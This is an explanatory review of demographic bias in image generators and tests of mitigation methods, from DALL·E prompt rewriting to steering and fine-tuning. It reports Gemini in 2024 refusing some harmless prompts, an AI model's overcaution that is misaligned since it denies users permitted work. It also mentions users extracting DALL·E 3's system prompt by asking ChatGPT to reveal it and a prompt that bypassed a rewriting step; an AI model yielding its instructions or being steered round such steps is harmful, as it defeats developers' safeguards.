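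Chen and colleagues combine the normalised entropies for the three attributes into one score, where 1 means equal shares for all of them. With prompts that only asked for a person, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.86 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.73 to 0.82 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For prompts with loaded adjectives, such as "aggressive" and "professional", they reported a score near the bottom of the range across prompts. It rose from 0.64 to 0.72 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.37 to 0.56 for 3.5 Medium, so the hardest prompts still produced clearly uneven mixes.

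Standard measures of picture quality changed little. The average aesthetic score for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, for instance, went from 5.79 to 5.76.

The improvement in balance may be somewhat overstated, because Chen and colleagues used their own classifiers both to give the rewards and to measure the results. These classifiers labelled gender, age and race all correctly for about 90% of 518 test pictures. But those pictures came from generators without Fair-GRPO, and tuning against a classifier can lead a generator to make pictures that the classifier mislabels. Labels from human raters or an unrelated classifier would show how much of the gain is real.

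## Tests of methods that reduce the skew

In July 2022, OpenAI changed DALL·E 2 to make the people in its images better match the diversity of the world's population. The change applied when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without stating race or gender. After the change, users in the company's internal test were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

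The twelvefold increase doesn't show how much skew remained. It could be a rise from 1% of answers to 12% or from 8% to 96%, and OpenAI published neither the starting nor the final share. The users also judged only whether the images included people of diverse backgrounds, so nine white men and one Black man might have counted as diverse.

### Prompt rewriting in DALL·E 3

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions so that its rewritten prompts would specify gender and race where the user had left them open. The company also tried a second step, in which another language model revised the prompt again before the image model received it. OpenAI scored six combinations on a set of tasks that represented how it wanted the rewriting to work:

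| ChatGPT's instructions | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched DALL·E 3 with the tuned instructions and no second rewrite, citing trade-offs between latency, performance and user experience. That version gained 3.2 points over the untuned one, about a fifth of the best combination's 16.3-point gain. A second rewrite added at least 10 points whichever instructions ChatGPT had.

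The scores can only be compared with one another, and they measure the rewriting rather than the pictures. A score of 64.0 can't be converted into a share of women or white people. OpenAI tested the rewriting for gender and race bias but not for age bias, although images in the alpha trial had shown mostly young people.

Users obtained the widely quoted text of ChatGPT's instructions by asking the chatbot to reveal it. The version in The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* requires ChatGPT to state each person's descent and gender directly and to avoid giving everyone in an occupation the same gender or race. It contains nothing about age. ChatGPT produced the same text for different accounts, which suggests that it was genuine, but OpenAI had not confirmed it.

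A second version appears in *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. In this version, each descent should have equal probability, but the examples include both "Caucasian" and "White" and no East or Southeast Asian group. If ChatGPT had chosen evenly from those examples alone, a third of the people would have been white and none East Asian.

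The thread also has more direct evidence of rewriting, because the API returned the rewritten prompt along with the picture. A developer asked for a happy child named Kate making pizza with friends. The rewritten prompt made Kate an unnamed Caucasian girl and gave her four friends, one Hispanic, one South Asian, one Black and one Middle Eastern. One example can't show how often this happened or how closely the pictures followed the text.

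Image models don't always follow prompts that specify a person's gender, race or age. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) found that at least 5% of the pictures generated from prompts such as "female security guard" showed men. Stable Diffusion failed to follow these details more often than DALL·E 2 did.

### Rewriting with fixed or adaptive instructions

A general instruction to be fair may have very little effect. Park and colleagues tested several instructions on Qwen-Image and SANA 1.5, two generators in which a language model interprets the prompt. Their bias score is 0 when all groups have equal shares and 1 when only one group appears. For prompts that named only an occupation, a fixed fairness instruction raised the score slightly, from 0.859 to 0.880 for Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 for SANA.

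Rewriting the user's prompt barely changed the scores either. In one example, "A doctor" became "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which still doesn't specify the person's gender, race or age. By contrast, the DALL·E 3 instructions that users extracted required prompts to specify gender and descent.

The researchers' own method, FairPro, has the language model identify stereotypes that a prompt might trigger, then write a new system prompt for that request. It lowered the occupation scores to 0.804 for Qwen-Image and 0.746 for SANA. Across all 1,024 test prompts, Qwen-Image's score fell from 0.925 to 0.816 for gender and from 0.826 to 0.741 for ethnicity, but only from 0.978 to 0.958 for age.

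The gender scores overstate the skew between men and women if they were calculated across all three of the study's gender categories, because an even split between men and women would then score about 0.5. The age score of 0.958 can't be explained this way, since it means nearly everyone still belonged to one age group.

Rewriting prompts can also add a skew. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) describes an experiment that gave original and rewritten prompts to open image models with no rewriting step. The comparison linked the rewriting to cultural bias in the images. A developer who corrects only the image model could miss this source of bias. The study covers cultural representation, not the shares of men and women or of racial groups.

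### Asking for diversity in the prompt

Users can also ask for diversity themselves. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* compares neutral prompts with versions that add explicit diversity instructions, for five models and five occupations. Each combination of model, occupation and prompt produced ten pictures, and at least two people labelled each one. These are some of the clearest changes:

| Model and occupation | Women, neutral | Women, diversity prompt | Asian / Black / white, neutral | Asian / Black / white, diversity prompt |
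|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL Turbo, nurse | 100% | 100% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 0 / 100 / 0% |
| SDXL Turbo, teacher | 100% | 100% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 100 / 0 / 0% |
| Grok-2, software engineer | 0% | 100% | 10 / 0 / 90% | 60 / 40 / 0% |
| Imagen 4, chief executive | 50% | 90% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 89 / 11 / 0% |
| DALL·E 3, chief executive | 70% | 100% | 80 / 10 / 10% | 40 / 20 / 40% |
| FLUX.1-dev, software engineer | 0% | 43% | 30 / 0 / 70% | 33 / 33 / 33% |

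The software engineers in FLUX.1-dev's images became much more balanced, but in several other cases one group replaced another. The nurses in SDXL Turbo's images went from all white to all Black, and the teachers from all white to all Asian. Chance can't plausibly explain a complete switch, even with only ten pictures.

On average across all 25 combinations of model and occupation, switching from neutral prompts to diversity prompts raised the share of women from 52% to 75% and lowered the white share from 56% to 15%. But the average distance from an even gender split within each combination hardly changed, from 37.0 points to 36.6. Giving the three racial groups equal shares would have required changing the race of 49% of the people in the images made with neutral prompts, and 40% in those made with diversity prompts.

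DALL·E 3's neutral prompts produced mostly Asian people, whereas OpenAI's 2025 test found 90% white people, so the API may also have rewritten the neutral prompts before they reached the image model. If so, the study compared one form of mitigation with another for that model.

### Choosing the mix in advance

Nizam and Davis avoid these swings by setting the number of pictures of each group before generating any. In their method, target-based prompting, the user chooses the mix of groups. A language model writes a prompt for each group, and the program divides the pictures among the prompts to match that mix. For 60 pictures of doctors with equal shares of light, medium and dark skin, it would use each of the three prompts 20 times.

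The researchers tested equal shares with 30 occupations, making 50 pictures of each, with and without the method. They measured the error as

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{3}(p_i - q_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of light, medium or dark skin in the pictures and $q_i$ is the target share. The average error fell from 0.129 to 0.030 for Realistic Vision 5.1, a variant of Stable Diffusion, from 0.147 to 0.013 for SDXL Turbo, from 0.039 to 0.012 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.029 to 0.007 for DALL·E 2. An error of 0.030 could mean, for example, that one skin-tone group has 47% of the people and the other two about 26% each.

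With Realistic Vision, people with the second-lightest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types fell from 69% to 27% of those shown in high-status jobs, still well above an equal share of 17%. Part of the remaining error probably arose because the prompts for most occupations specified race, while the researchers measured skin tone. When prompts about suspected or convicted criminals specified skin tone directly, each type came within two percentage points of its target.

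The paper's error figures may understate the improvement. It reports a starting error of 0.179 for high-status jobs, but a split of at least 69% light skin and under 2% dark skin would give an error of at least 0.22.

Two earlier methods increased Realistic Vision's skew. EntiGen, which uses fixed variations of the prompt, had an average error of 0.378. Between 77% and 93% of the people in its images had dark skin, depending on the status of the job. ITI-GEN, which learns new prompt components from reference photographs, had an error of 0.335.

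Nizam and Davis think this happens because captions often mention dark skin but rarely light skin, so the words for dark skin have a much stronger effect. This explanation fits the evidence on training captions, but they didn't test it by changing the captions.

Target-based prompting works without access to the model, so it suits closed commercial products. But it balances people across a batch of images, so a user who makes one picture still gets one person. The study also measured only skin tone, not gender or age. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) tests another method that changes only the prompt, revising it repeatedly with a knowledge graph (a structured store of facts). The paper reports substantial reductions in gender, race, age and intersectional disparities.

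### Steering the model while it draws

Researchers with access to a model's network can change the skew without changing the prompt. An early method, Fair Diffusion (2023), steers images towards a chosen group during denoising. In Nizam and Davis's comparison, it reduced the average skin-tone error from 0.129 to 0.086. But for low-status jobs the error nearly doubled, from 0.087 to 0.170, because the model already favoured darker skin for those jobs and the method pushed it further.

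*EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) steers the cross-attention layers, where the prompt influences the image. It first compares the layers' activity on prompts that mention an attribute, such as "male", with their activity on matching prompts that don't. The difference gives a steering vector, a direction associated with that attribute.

When a new prompt arrives, the program checks the activity at the first denoising step for signs that the prompt already specifies the attribute. If it does, the program leaves the picture alone. If it doesn't, the program picks a group at random with equal probability and changes each cross-attention output $h$ to

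$$h' = h_\perp + \alpha s_a.$$

Here $h_\perp$ is $h$ with the directions for all the groups removed, $s_a$ is the steering vector for the chosen group, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The program removes the old directions before adding the one for a woman because $h$ may already point towards a man.

The researchers tested eight occupations, with 1,000 pictures of each per model. The table gives the average distance from equal shares, in percentage points:

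| Attribute | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 40.3 | 5.1 |
| Gender | SDXL | 38.1 | 7.5 |
| Gender | SANA | 47.3 | 9.7 |
| Race, five groups | SDXL | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Race, five groups | SANA | 17.8 | 3.9 |
| Age, three groups | SDXL | 27.6 | 11.5 |
| Age, three groups | SANA | 38.7 | 6.0 |

With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of men among nurses rose from 0.7% to 43.2%, and the share of women among chief executives rose from 3% to 48.3%. These results are among the strongest for any method. In the same test, Fair Diffusion left an average gender gap of 16.7 points. Only 16.2% of the nurses it generated were men, but it overshot for pilots, 73.9% of whom were women.

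The main results rely on CLIP to label the people in the images. Gaintseva and colleagues also had two annotators label 600 images, checked GPT-4o against those labels, and then recalculated the results with GPT-4o. The reductions in skew were as large as those measured with CLIP, or larger.

EquiSteer worked less well on prompts for scenes with several people. SANA's gender gap fell only from 29.5 to 15.5 points, probably because EquiSteer steers the whole picture and can't control each person separately. SDXL's gap fell much more, from 26.2 to 4.5 points.

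### Fine-tuning towards a target

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it can produce a more even mix without extra steps for each picture. In *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (2023), Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues fine-tuned models on synthetic pictures made from prompts that combined different ethnicities, genders, ages and professions. Their fairness measure improved by 150% for skin tone and 97.7% for gender. Like DALL·E 2's twelvefold increase, these are relative gains, so they don't show how much skew remains.

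This is the closest public test of OpenAI's 2025 plan to add more diverse examples to post-training. OpenAI has not published results from the plan itself.

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, reward a generator for producing sets of pictures that include every demographic group. A classifier scores each picture for each group, and the reward is the sum of each group's highest score. If a set shows only white people, adding a Black person therefore raises the reward much more than adding another white person.

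If each picture clearly belongs to one group and group $d$ has share $q_d$, the expected number of groups in a set of $k$ pictures is

$$\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left[1-(1-q_d)^k\right].$$

With two groups and sets of four pictures, the expected number of groups shown in a set is 1.34 for a 90/10 split and 1.88 for an even split. Equal shares always give the highest value when a set has more than one picture. With only one picture, the value is the same for every mix, so scoring pictures one at a time doesn't reward the generator for varying them.

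The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium this way and tested it on 200 occupation prompts not used in training. Before tuning, 40–57% of the people in the images, depending on the labeller, would have had to belong to a different race for the five groups to have equal shares. After tuning, the figure was 18–28%. For the ten combinations of race and gender, it fell from 42–52% to 20–25%.

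Two of the three labellers were not used in training, so the gain does not come only from fitting the images to one classifier. Measured with FairFace, the race gap was 35% with a reward based on counting groups, like the one Chen and colleagues used, and 18% with the new method.

But these scores pool all the prompts, so a generator that drew only white chief executives and only Asian nurses could look more balanced than it would on either prompt alone.

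### Prompts outside the test set

The best direct evidence that skews remain after mitigation comes from tests with new prompts. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2025) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two versions debiased by other researchers, one through fine-tuning and one through steering. A language model wrote prompts that didn't state gender, and classifiers used the generator's internal activity to guide it towards prompts that produced more men.

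| Prompts | Men, original | Men, fine-tuned | Men, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated occupation prompts | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Prompts from a language model | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Prompts from the guided search | 91% | 76% | 67% |

The fine-tuned version looked almost perfectly balanced with the curated prompts, which resembled those its developers had used. The guided search found natural-sounding prompts that brought back a male majority of 76%. Because the search was designed to find bad cases, that figure isn't an estimate of what ordinary users would see.

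The results for race are more worrying because the skew appeared without a search for prompts that would bring it out. With curated prompts, 28% of the people in the fine-tuned version's images were white and 23% were Black, close to the 25% that each of four groups would have if shares were equal. With prompts that a language model wrote without guidance, 48% were white and 13% were Black.

Small details in a prompt can change who appears. Men made up 58% of the artists the original model generated, but 79% when the prompt added "focusing intently" and 16% when it added "ethereally beautiful". A developer who balances the results for "a photo of an artist" may therefore leave the skew uncorrected for most of the other ways people describe artists.

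### Side effects on other attributes

Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, also tested whether correcting one attribute affects others. They used ITI-GEN to correct eight attributes, one at a time, in Stable Diffusion 1.4 images of 26 occupations. The skew in other attributes worsened in over 29% of cases. The attributes included clothing, emotion and surroundings, so this figure doesn't cover only demographics.

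In one of their examples, a model drew South Asian athletes mostly as men, so including more South Asian athletes would also add men. To account for such links, the researchers generate images with each attribute specified and measure how the others change. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual results of applying ITI-GEN.

They then built a method that uses these predictions to choose which attribute to correct next. It left an average bias of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.52 for ITI-GEN. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers made ITI-GEN handle more than three attributes at once, which it wasn't designed to do.

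Correcting several attributes can still leave some combinations missing. If half the people in a batch are white men and half are Black women, gender and race are each evenly split, but there are no white women or Black men. Gaintseva and colleagues corrected gender, race, age and body type together, but in their main results they measured each attribute separately. Onoda and colleagues counted combinations of race and gender and found that a substantial skew remained.

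### Why age often remains skewed

The simplest reason the skew toward young people remains is that many developers and researchers leave age out of their work on bias. Neither OpenAI's tests of prompt rewriting nor the extracted instructions for DALL·E 3 covered it. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) groups 36 papers under gender, skin tone and geo-cultural bias, with no category for age.

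Age may also be harder to correct. *FairImagen* (2025) describes it as particularly challenging because exact ages are hard to tell apart in pictures. In *LightFair* (2025), a method that adjusts the text encoder reduced the age-bias score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.65 to 0.34. The "old" group in that test starts at 39, so a model could score perfectly without showing anyone over 60.

Other results show that the age skew can be reduced. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (2025) reports a method that corrected gender, race and age together, reducing a combined bias score from 0.45 to 0.05 for simple prompts and from 0.46 to 0.08 for complex ones. EquiSteer also greatly reduced SANA's age gap. But no published test shows how DALL·E 3's images would have changed if OpenAI had included age in its prompt rewriting.

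### Later updates and gaps in rewriting

Further training, or fine-tuning, can also weaken a correction. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) tested this with a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that researchers had edited to balance gender. All four fine-tuning methods weakened the correction for all six occupations. DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject from a few pictures, weakened it least on average. Developers who update a corrected model would therefore need to measure the skew again.

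The evidence that rewriting misses some prompts is weaker. OpenAI's system card gives one example, a request for two people who work at "The Bank of the People" and hold signs saying "we the people". The company wrote that this prompt could bypass the step that adds diversity, but didn't report how often it did or what other prompts had the same effect.

The skew may also depend on whether prompts are sent through the API or ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that the two versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes had different safeguards, though the forum example shows that the API also rewrote at least some prompts. A fair test would send the same under-specified prompts through both, save the rewritten versions and count who appears in the pictures.

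## Whether reducing the skew makes images less accurate to the prompt

A method that changes who appears in a picture can also change something the user asked for. If the prompt is "a white veterinarian with a dog" and the picture shows a Black veterinarian, the picture contradicts what the user stated. If the prompt is "the Founding Fathers of the United States" and half the group are women, the picture contradicts what the prompt implies, even though the prompt never mentions gender. A picture can also show a suitable person but still match the prompt badly because the dog is missing or the hands are deformed.

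The prompt "a veterinarian" doesn't state or imply a gender or race, so a veterinarian of any gender or race fits it. Mitigation can make the image less accurate to the prompt only if it damages something else in the image.

### Gemini's pictures of people in February 2024

Google added an Imagen 2 image generator to its Gemini chatbot app at the start of February 2024. Gizmodo (2024) reported that within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and complaining that Gemini apparently would not generate images of white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on February 22, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

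The next day, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

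Gemini's historical pictures contradicted what the prompts implied, and it also refused some explicit requests to draw a white person. By Google's account, these problems had different causes, so teaching Gemini to recognise historical prompts would have fixed only the historical pictures.

The incident shows that a diversity rule can make images inaccurate when a developer applies it without checking the context. Showing a range of people suits a prompt for someone walking a dog, but not one for soldiers of the Third Reich. The pictures also failed to meet Google's own standard, since Raghavan wrote that prompts about particular cultural or historical contexts should get accurate results.

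The Gemini case doesn't show how often mitigation causes such errors, in Gemini or anywhere else. Users share the most striking failures, and Google didn't say in its explanation how many prompts were affected or how accurate the pictures were before the tuning. One product's failure also can't show that every method of reducing a skew has this flaw.

Google began letting users generate images of people again in late August 2024, first for paying subscribers, using the newer Imagen 3. The later Gemini model that Balestri tested through the API generated almost only white people, with no sign of the earlier over-correction.

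### Details that DALL·E 3's prompt rewriting added

OpenAI had described a milder version of the problem in October 2023. It calls a prompt "grounded" if it specifies the details that matter, and it had ChatGPT add such details to prompts that lacked them. Especially in early versions, ChatGPT also changed details the user had given, added people to scenes and gave human characteristics to things that weren't human. OpenAI calls this over-grounding.

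Its example is a kingdom of potatoes ruled by tiny potato kings. One rewritten prompt adds a middle-aged Filipino man with tan skin and curly dark hair, and a young white woman with freckles, alongside the potato citizens. The picture is less accurate because the scene didn't need any humans, whatever their race or gender.

Adding a demographic word can also change the rest of the scene. OpenAI compared two prompts for an elderly gentleman reading a newspaper in a park, identical except that one described the man as Japanese. The added word changed his appearance and transformed the blurred park behind him.

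OpenAI didn't report how often over-grounding happened, but it acknowledged that automatic rewriting may change a prompt's meaning, introduce its own biases and conflict with an individual user's preferences.

### The cost for pictures of historical groups

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how a blunt diversity instruction affects the historical accuracy of generated images. They had GPT-4o propose historical events and groups of participants, then retrieved Wikipedia passages about them. GPT-4o used these passages to record which races or genders had taken part. The test has 756 records, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Two people checked 130 of them and found about 93% correct.

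For each record, the researchers asked for a picture showing the faces of representative participants. They then added to the prompt either a request for people "from diverse racial groups" (or gender groups) or a statement that anyone could have the role regardless of race or gender. They labelled the faces with FairFace.

Their accuracy score is the share of groups whose presence or absence in the picture matches the historical record. The Founding Fathers were all white, so a picture with white, Black and East Asian men is wrong about two of FairFace's seven race groups and scores 5/7, or 71%. Without any diversity instruction, DALL·E 3 averaged 64.9% for race and 78.4% for gender. The table shows its scores with each instruction, alone and combined with three possible remedies.

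| Added to the prompt | Race, "diverse groups" | Race, "irrespective" | Gender, "diverse groups" | Gender, "irrespective" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity instruction only | 56.6% | 56.4% | 71.7% | 69.7% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% | 62.9% | 70.0% | 71.8% |
| With facts recalled by a language model | 66.1% | 60.9% | 80.2% | 78.1% |
| With facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 69.5% | 77.5% | 79.3% |

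The instructions clearly made the pictures less accurate, but most of the error was there without them. DALL·E 3's pictures were wrong on an average of 2.5 of the seven race groups without an instruction and 3.0 with one. Part of the error without an instruction probably comes from the labels, because a single mislabelled face can add a group that isn't in the picture. Mislabelling affects both scores, so the difference between them is more reliable than either score.

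The paper reports that the instructions increased the divergence from the true level of diversity by 181.66% on average. This average of relative increases needs careful reading because gender dominates it. The gender gap started small, at about 5 percentage points, and grew to 21, while the race gap grew from 19 points to about 30. One of the gender results is also doubtful because all four of its scores are identical to those for Stable Diffusion, which suggests a copying error.

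The instructions increased the variety of races in 54.7% of cases. Accuracy fell in 63.8% of those cases, but not in the rest. Some historical groups were racially mixed, so images of them that show only white people are also inaccurate.

The remedies have a language model analyze the request before DALL·E 3 draws the image. Telling the language model to think step by step made race more accurate but barely helped with gender. In some cases it correctly inferred that only men had taken part but still followed the diversity instruction. Giving it specific facts worked better. With facts from Wikipedia, race accuracy rose above what it had been without any diversity instruction, and gender accuracy returned to about what it had been.

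This test somewhat favours the Wikipedia remedy, because the researchers retrieved its facts with the same method they had used to build the answer key. Every prompt was about a historical group, so the results don't show whether the remedy would preserve variety for a prompt like "a doctor".

### When variety and accuracy have to conflict

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, proved that a trade-off is unavoidable when a question has only one correct group. Suppose there are $k$ possible groups and a model draws the correct one in a share $a$ of its pictures. Its normalised entropy can be no higher than

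$$H_{\max} = -\frac{1}{\log k}\left[a \log a + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{k-1}\right].$$

With two genders, a model that is 90% accurate can have an entropy of at most 0.47, and a model that is 100% accurate has an entropy of 0.

The proof is correct, but it applies to one prompt at a time. If only a man is correct for "the Pope", every picture of a woman makes the images more varied but less accurate. A model can still draw only men for that prompt and equal numbers of men and women for "a doctor", which is the best possible result for each prompt.

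Huang and colleagues' experiments don't establish how often the trade-off occurs in real models. Huang and colleagues asked four image models for portraits representing the group with the highest or lowest value of an American statistic, such as the unemployment rate. The models did little better than guessing. DALL·E 3 was the most accurate, at 58% for gender (50% by chance) and 30% for race (25% by chance).

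These prompts are also an odd way to test a portrait's accuracy, because a small group can have the highest unemployment rate while most unemployed people belong to a larger one.

OpenAI's March 2025 test is more relevant because it used prompts that call for people with particular attributes, such as "the founding fathers" and "a stereotypical Indian person". The people shown had the expected attributes 97% of the time with GPT-4o's image generator and 92% of the time with DALL·E 3. In OpenAI's demographic results, GPT-4o also produced more varied people than DALL·E 3 for under-specified prompts, so its greater variety did not come with lower accuracy on this test.

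This is good evidence that a more varied default doesn't have to reduce historical accuracy. It can't rule out that OpenAI's bias mitigation reduced accuracy, because the models differ in design, training and general ability. Comparing the same version of GPT-4o with and without mitigation would be a better test.

OpenAI also didn't publish the number of prompts or the groups they covered. A model that always drew white men would score well on prompts for the Founding Fathers, so a test made up mostly of such groups would give higher scores to models with the usual skew.

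OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o had "saturated" the test, meaning it left little room to measure improvement. OpenAI doesn't report a new version of the test in its system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and Images 2.5. The thinking mode in Images 2.0 can search the web before it draws, much like Wan and colleagues' Wikipedia remedy, so a harder historical test could show whether searching helps.

### Correcting only the prompts that leave people open

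A mitigation method can avoid much of the conflict between reducing skew and following the prompt if it first checks whether the prompt already determines who should appear. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, tested this by generating 100 images for each of 60 descriptions of people. Twenty descriptions, such as "farmer", left gender and race open, 20 implied a gender, such as "pope" and "actress", and 20 implied a race, such as "samurai".

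The pictures were scored for precision and recall. Precision falls when a model shows people who don't fit the description, such as women for "pope" if only a man fits it. Recall falls when the model leaves out people who do fit, such as when it shows only men for "farmer", which fits both men and women.

Nearly all of the nine models had high precision, meaning they rarely added variety where it didn't belong. But most had low recall, so they often failed to show variety when it was appropriate. Adobe's Firefly was the exception, with the highest recall, but it over-corrected more often than the others.

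The researchers then compared ways of correcting Stable Diffusion 3.5. Steering images towards randomly chosen genders and races, regardless of the prompt, produced people who did not fit it. The better methods first had a language model make several attempts at completing a sentence about the gender and descent of the person described, then used the majority answer to decide which attributes to vary. Adding those attributes to the prompt gave the highest precision and recall, both better than the uncorrected model's.

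The answer key for such a test can be disputed. Friedrich and colleagues list "roman legionary" among the descriptions that imply a race, though the legions recruited in North Africa and the Near East as well as in Europe. The same list includes "olympic medal winner", which seems to be a mistake. *Synthetic History* (2025) allows for mixed groups by using a language model to estimate the percentage of each race and gender for an activity in a given period, but its standard is only as good as those estimates.

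*FairImagen* tested prompts such as "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith". A method that changed the prompts to assign genders evenly produced some images of women. FairImagen's own method, which removes the parts of a prompt's numerical representation that distinguish demographic groups, left the historical figures mostly male.

The researchers say that FairImagen respects strong associations in the prompt. The method may also correct less strongly. On ordinary occupation prompts, it reached a gender-balance score of 0.56, where 1 means equal shares, compared with 0.73 for the prompt-based method. A female King of France contradicts the title "King", but a female blacksmith in the Middle Ages is at most unusual.

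### Scores for prompt match and picture quality

Most mitigation studies measure accuracy with general scores, usually CLIP's score for how well an image matches its prompt. Onoda and colleagues reported this score for their fine-tuning method and several alternatives, and they measured quality with PickScore and an aesthetic score. All the methods started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The balance column shows how evenly the images are split among five race groups, based on FairFace labels, with 1 meaning equal shares.

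| Method | Race balance | CLIP prompt match | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.49 | 0.222 | 0.784 | 5.42 |
| FairImagen | 0.52 | 0.152 | 0.731 | 5.42 |
| Weak Guidance, a steering method | 0.74 | 0.156 | 0.733 | 5.51 |
| Fine-tuning with a reward based on counts | 0.56 | 0.222 | 0.784 | 5.43 |
| Onoda and colleagues' fine-tuning | 0.77 | 0.225 | 0.793 | 5.56 |

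Fine-tuning improved balance the most, with no measured drop in the prompt-match score. Weak Guidance improved balance nearly as much but lost about 30% of that score. FairImagen lost slightly more and improved balance very little.

FairImagen did much better in its own paper's test. Correcting race lowered its prompt-match score by only about 3%, from 0.785 to 0.760 on a different scale, while race balance rose from 0.19 to 0.39. The settings probably explain much of the difference. Onoda and colleagues chose the settings that gave the most balance, whereas the FairImagen paper used those with the best average of balance, prompt match and quality. The paper also found that a stronger correction generally lowered prompt match and quality. Correcting gender and race together made pictures of a chief executive inconsistent in background and style.

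Onoda and colleagues also checked for one form of over-grounding by giving their tuned model 80 prompts that didn't involve people. It didn't add people to any of the images. But they trained the model towards equal shares, and they acknowledge that this target doesn't suit prompts whose context implies a particular group. They tested occupations but didn't test prompts for popes or samurai, so the good scores in the table don't rule out a Gemini-style failure.

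Such a failure might barely change a general score. Suppose a method puts an unsuitable person in 5% of the test pictures, and the CLIP score of each of those pictures falls from 0.22 to 0.20. The average would fall by only 0.001, a third of the improvement that Onoda and colleagues measured. A test that contains only occupations may produce no demographic errors at all.

CLIP can recognise demographic details such as gender very accurately, but the prompt-match score combines the person, setting, clothes and style in one number. The prompt "the Founding Fathers" doesn't include the word "white" or "male", so whether the score falls when the picture shows women or people of other races depends on what CLIP has learned to associate with the phrase.

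CLIP's stereotyped associations can also lower the score of an accurate picture. In Abdel Magid and colleagues' experiment, raising the CLIP scores of occupation pictures turned some of the women into men. A small drop in the prompt-match score after mitigation could therefore mean that the pictures no longer fit CLIP's stereotypes, but a drop as large as 30% more likely means that they are less accurate to the prompt.

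Quality scores are no better at measuring accuracy to the prompt. MUSIQ, which FairImagen used, doesn't take the prompt into account. PickScore does, but Mannering and colleagues found that it also scores attractive faces higher, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate image.

To find demographic errors, researchers need to check each attribute separately, as OpenAI and Wan et al. did. They also need to score prompts that state an attribute, imply one or leave it open separately, because an overall average could hide failures on one type of prompt behind good results on another.

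### The dispute over diversity nobody asked for

People who object to unrequested diversity have a strong case when the prompt states or implies who should appear, and Google and OpenAI agree with them on this. Under OpenAI's rule, a stated attribute takes priority even over historical accuracy, so a user who asks for a female pope should get one.

No gender or race would be inaccurate for an open prompt such as "a doctor", so the objection has to be about control. The system changes users' prompts in ways they may never see. Users may have had someone particular in mind, or wanted a typical member of the profession in their country. The added words can also alter the rest of the scene, as in the park example. The company decides which groups to add, and users may disagree with its choice.

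The main reply is that leaving the system alone doesn't give users control either. Someone who asks GPT Image 1.5 for "a human being" almost always gets a man. That default comes from the developer's choices of training pictures, filters and tuning, even if nobody intended it, and keeping it after measuring the skew is also a decision.

This reply refutes the idea that an uncorrected model is neutral. It doesn't show that the company's preferred mix is right, or that hidden changes to prompts are a good way to produce it. A developer can accept that some default is unavoidable and still tell users what it is.

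Nizam and Davis make the choice of target mix visible by having users pick it. Their system saves the original prompt, the chosen mix, its sources and the language model's confidence in them, so that others can check and contest the result. OpenAI points out that users of its products can state attributes in the prompt or change their personalisation settings.

These controls help most when users know what they want and notice that the picture differs from it. Someone who needs a quick illustration of a doctor may do neither, so the developer's default will usually decide who appears. The DALL·E 3 API returned the rewritten prompt to developers, and showing it beside the picture would let users see which details the system had added. It wouldn't reveal a skew in the image model itself, which can draw a man for "a doctor" even when the prompt doesn't mention gender.
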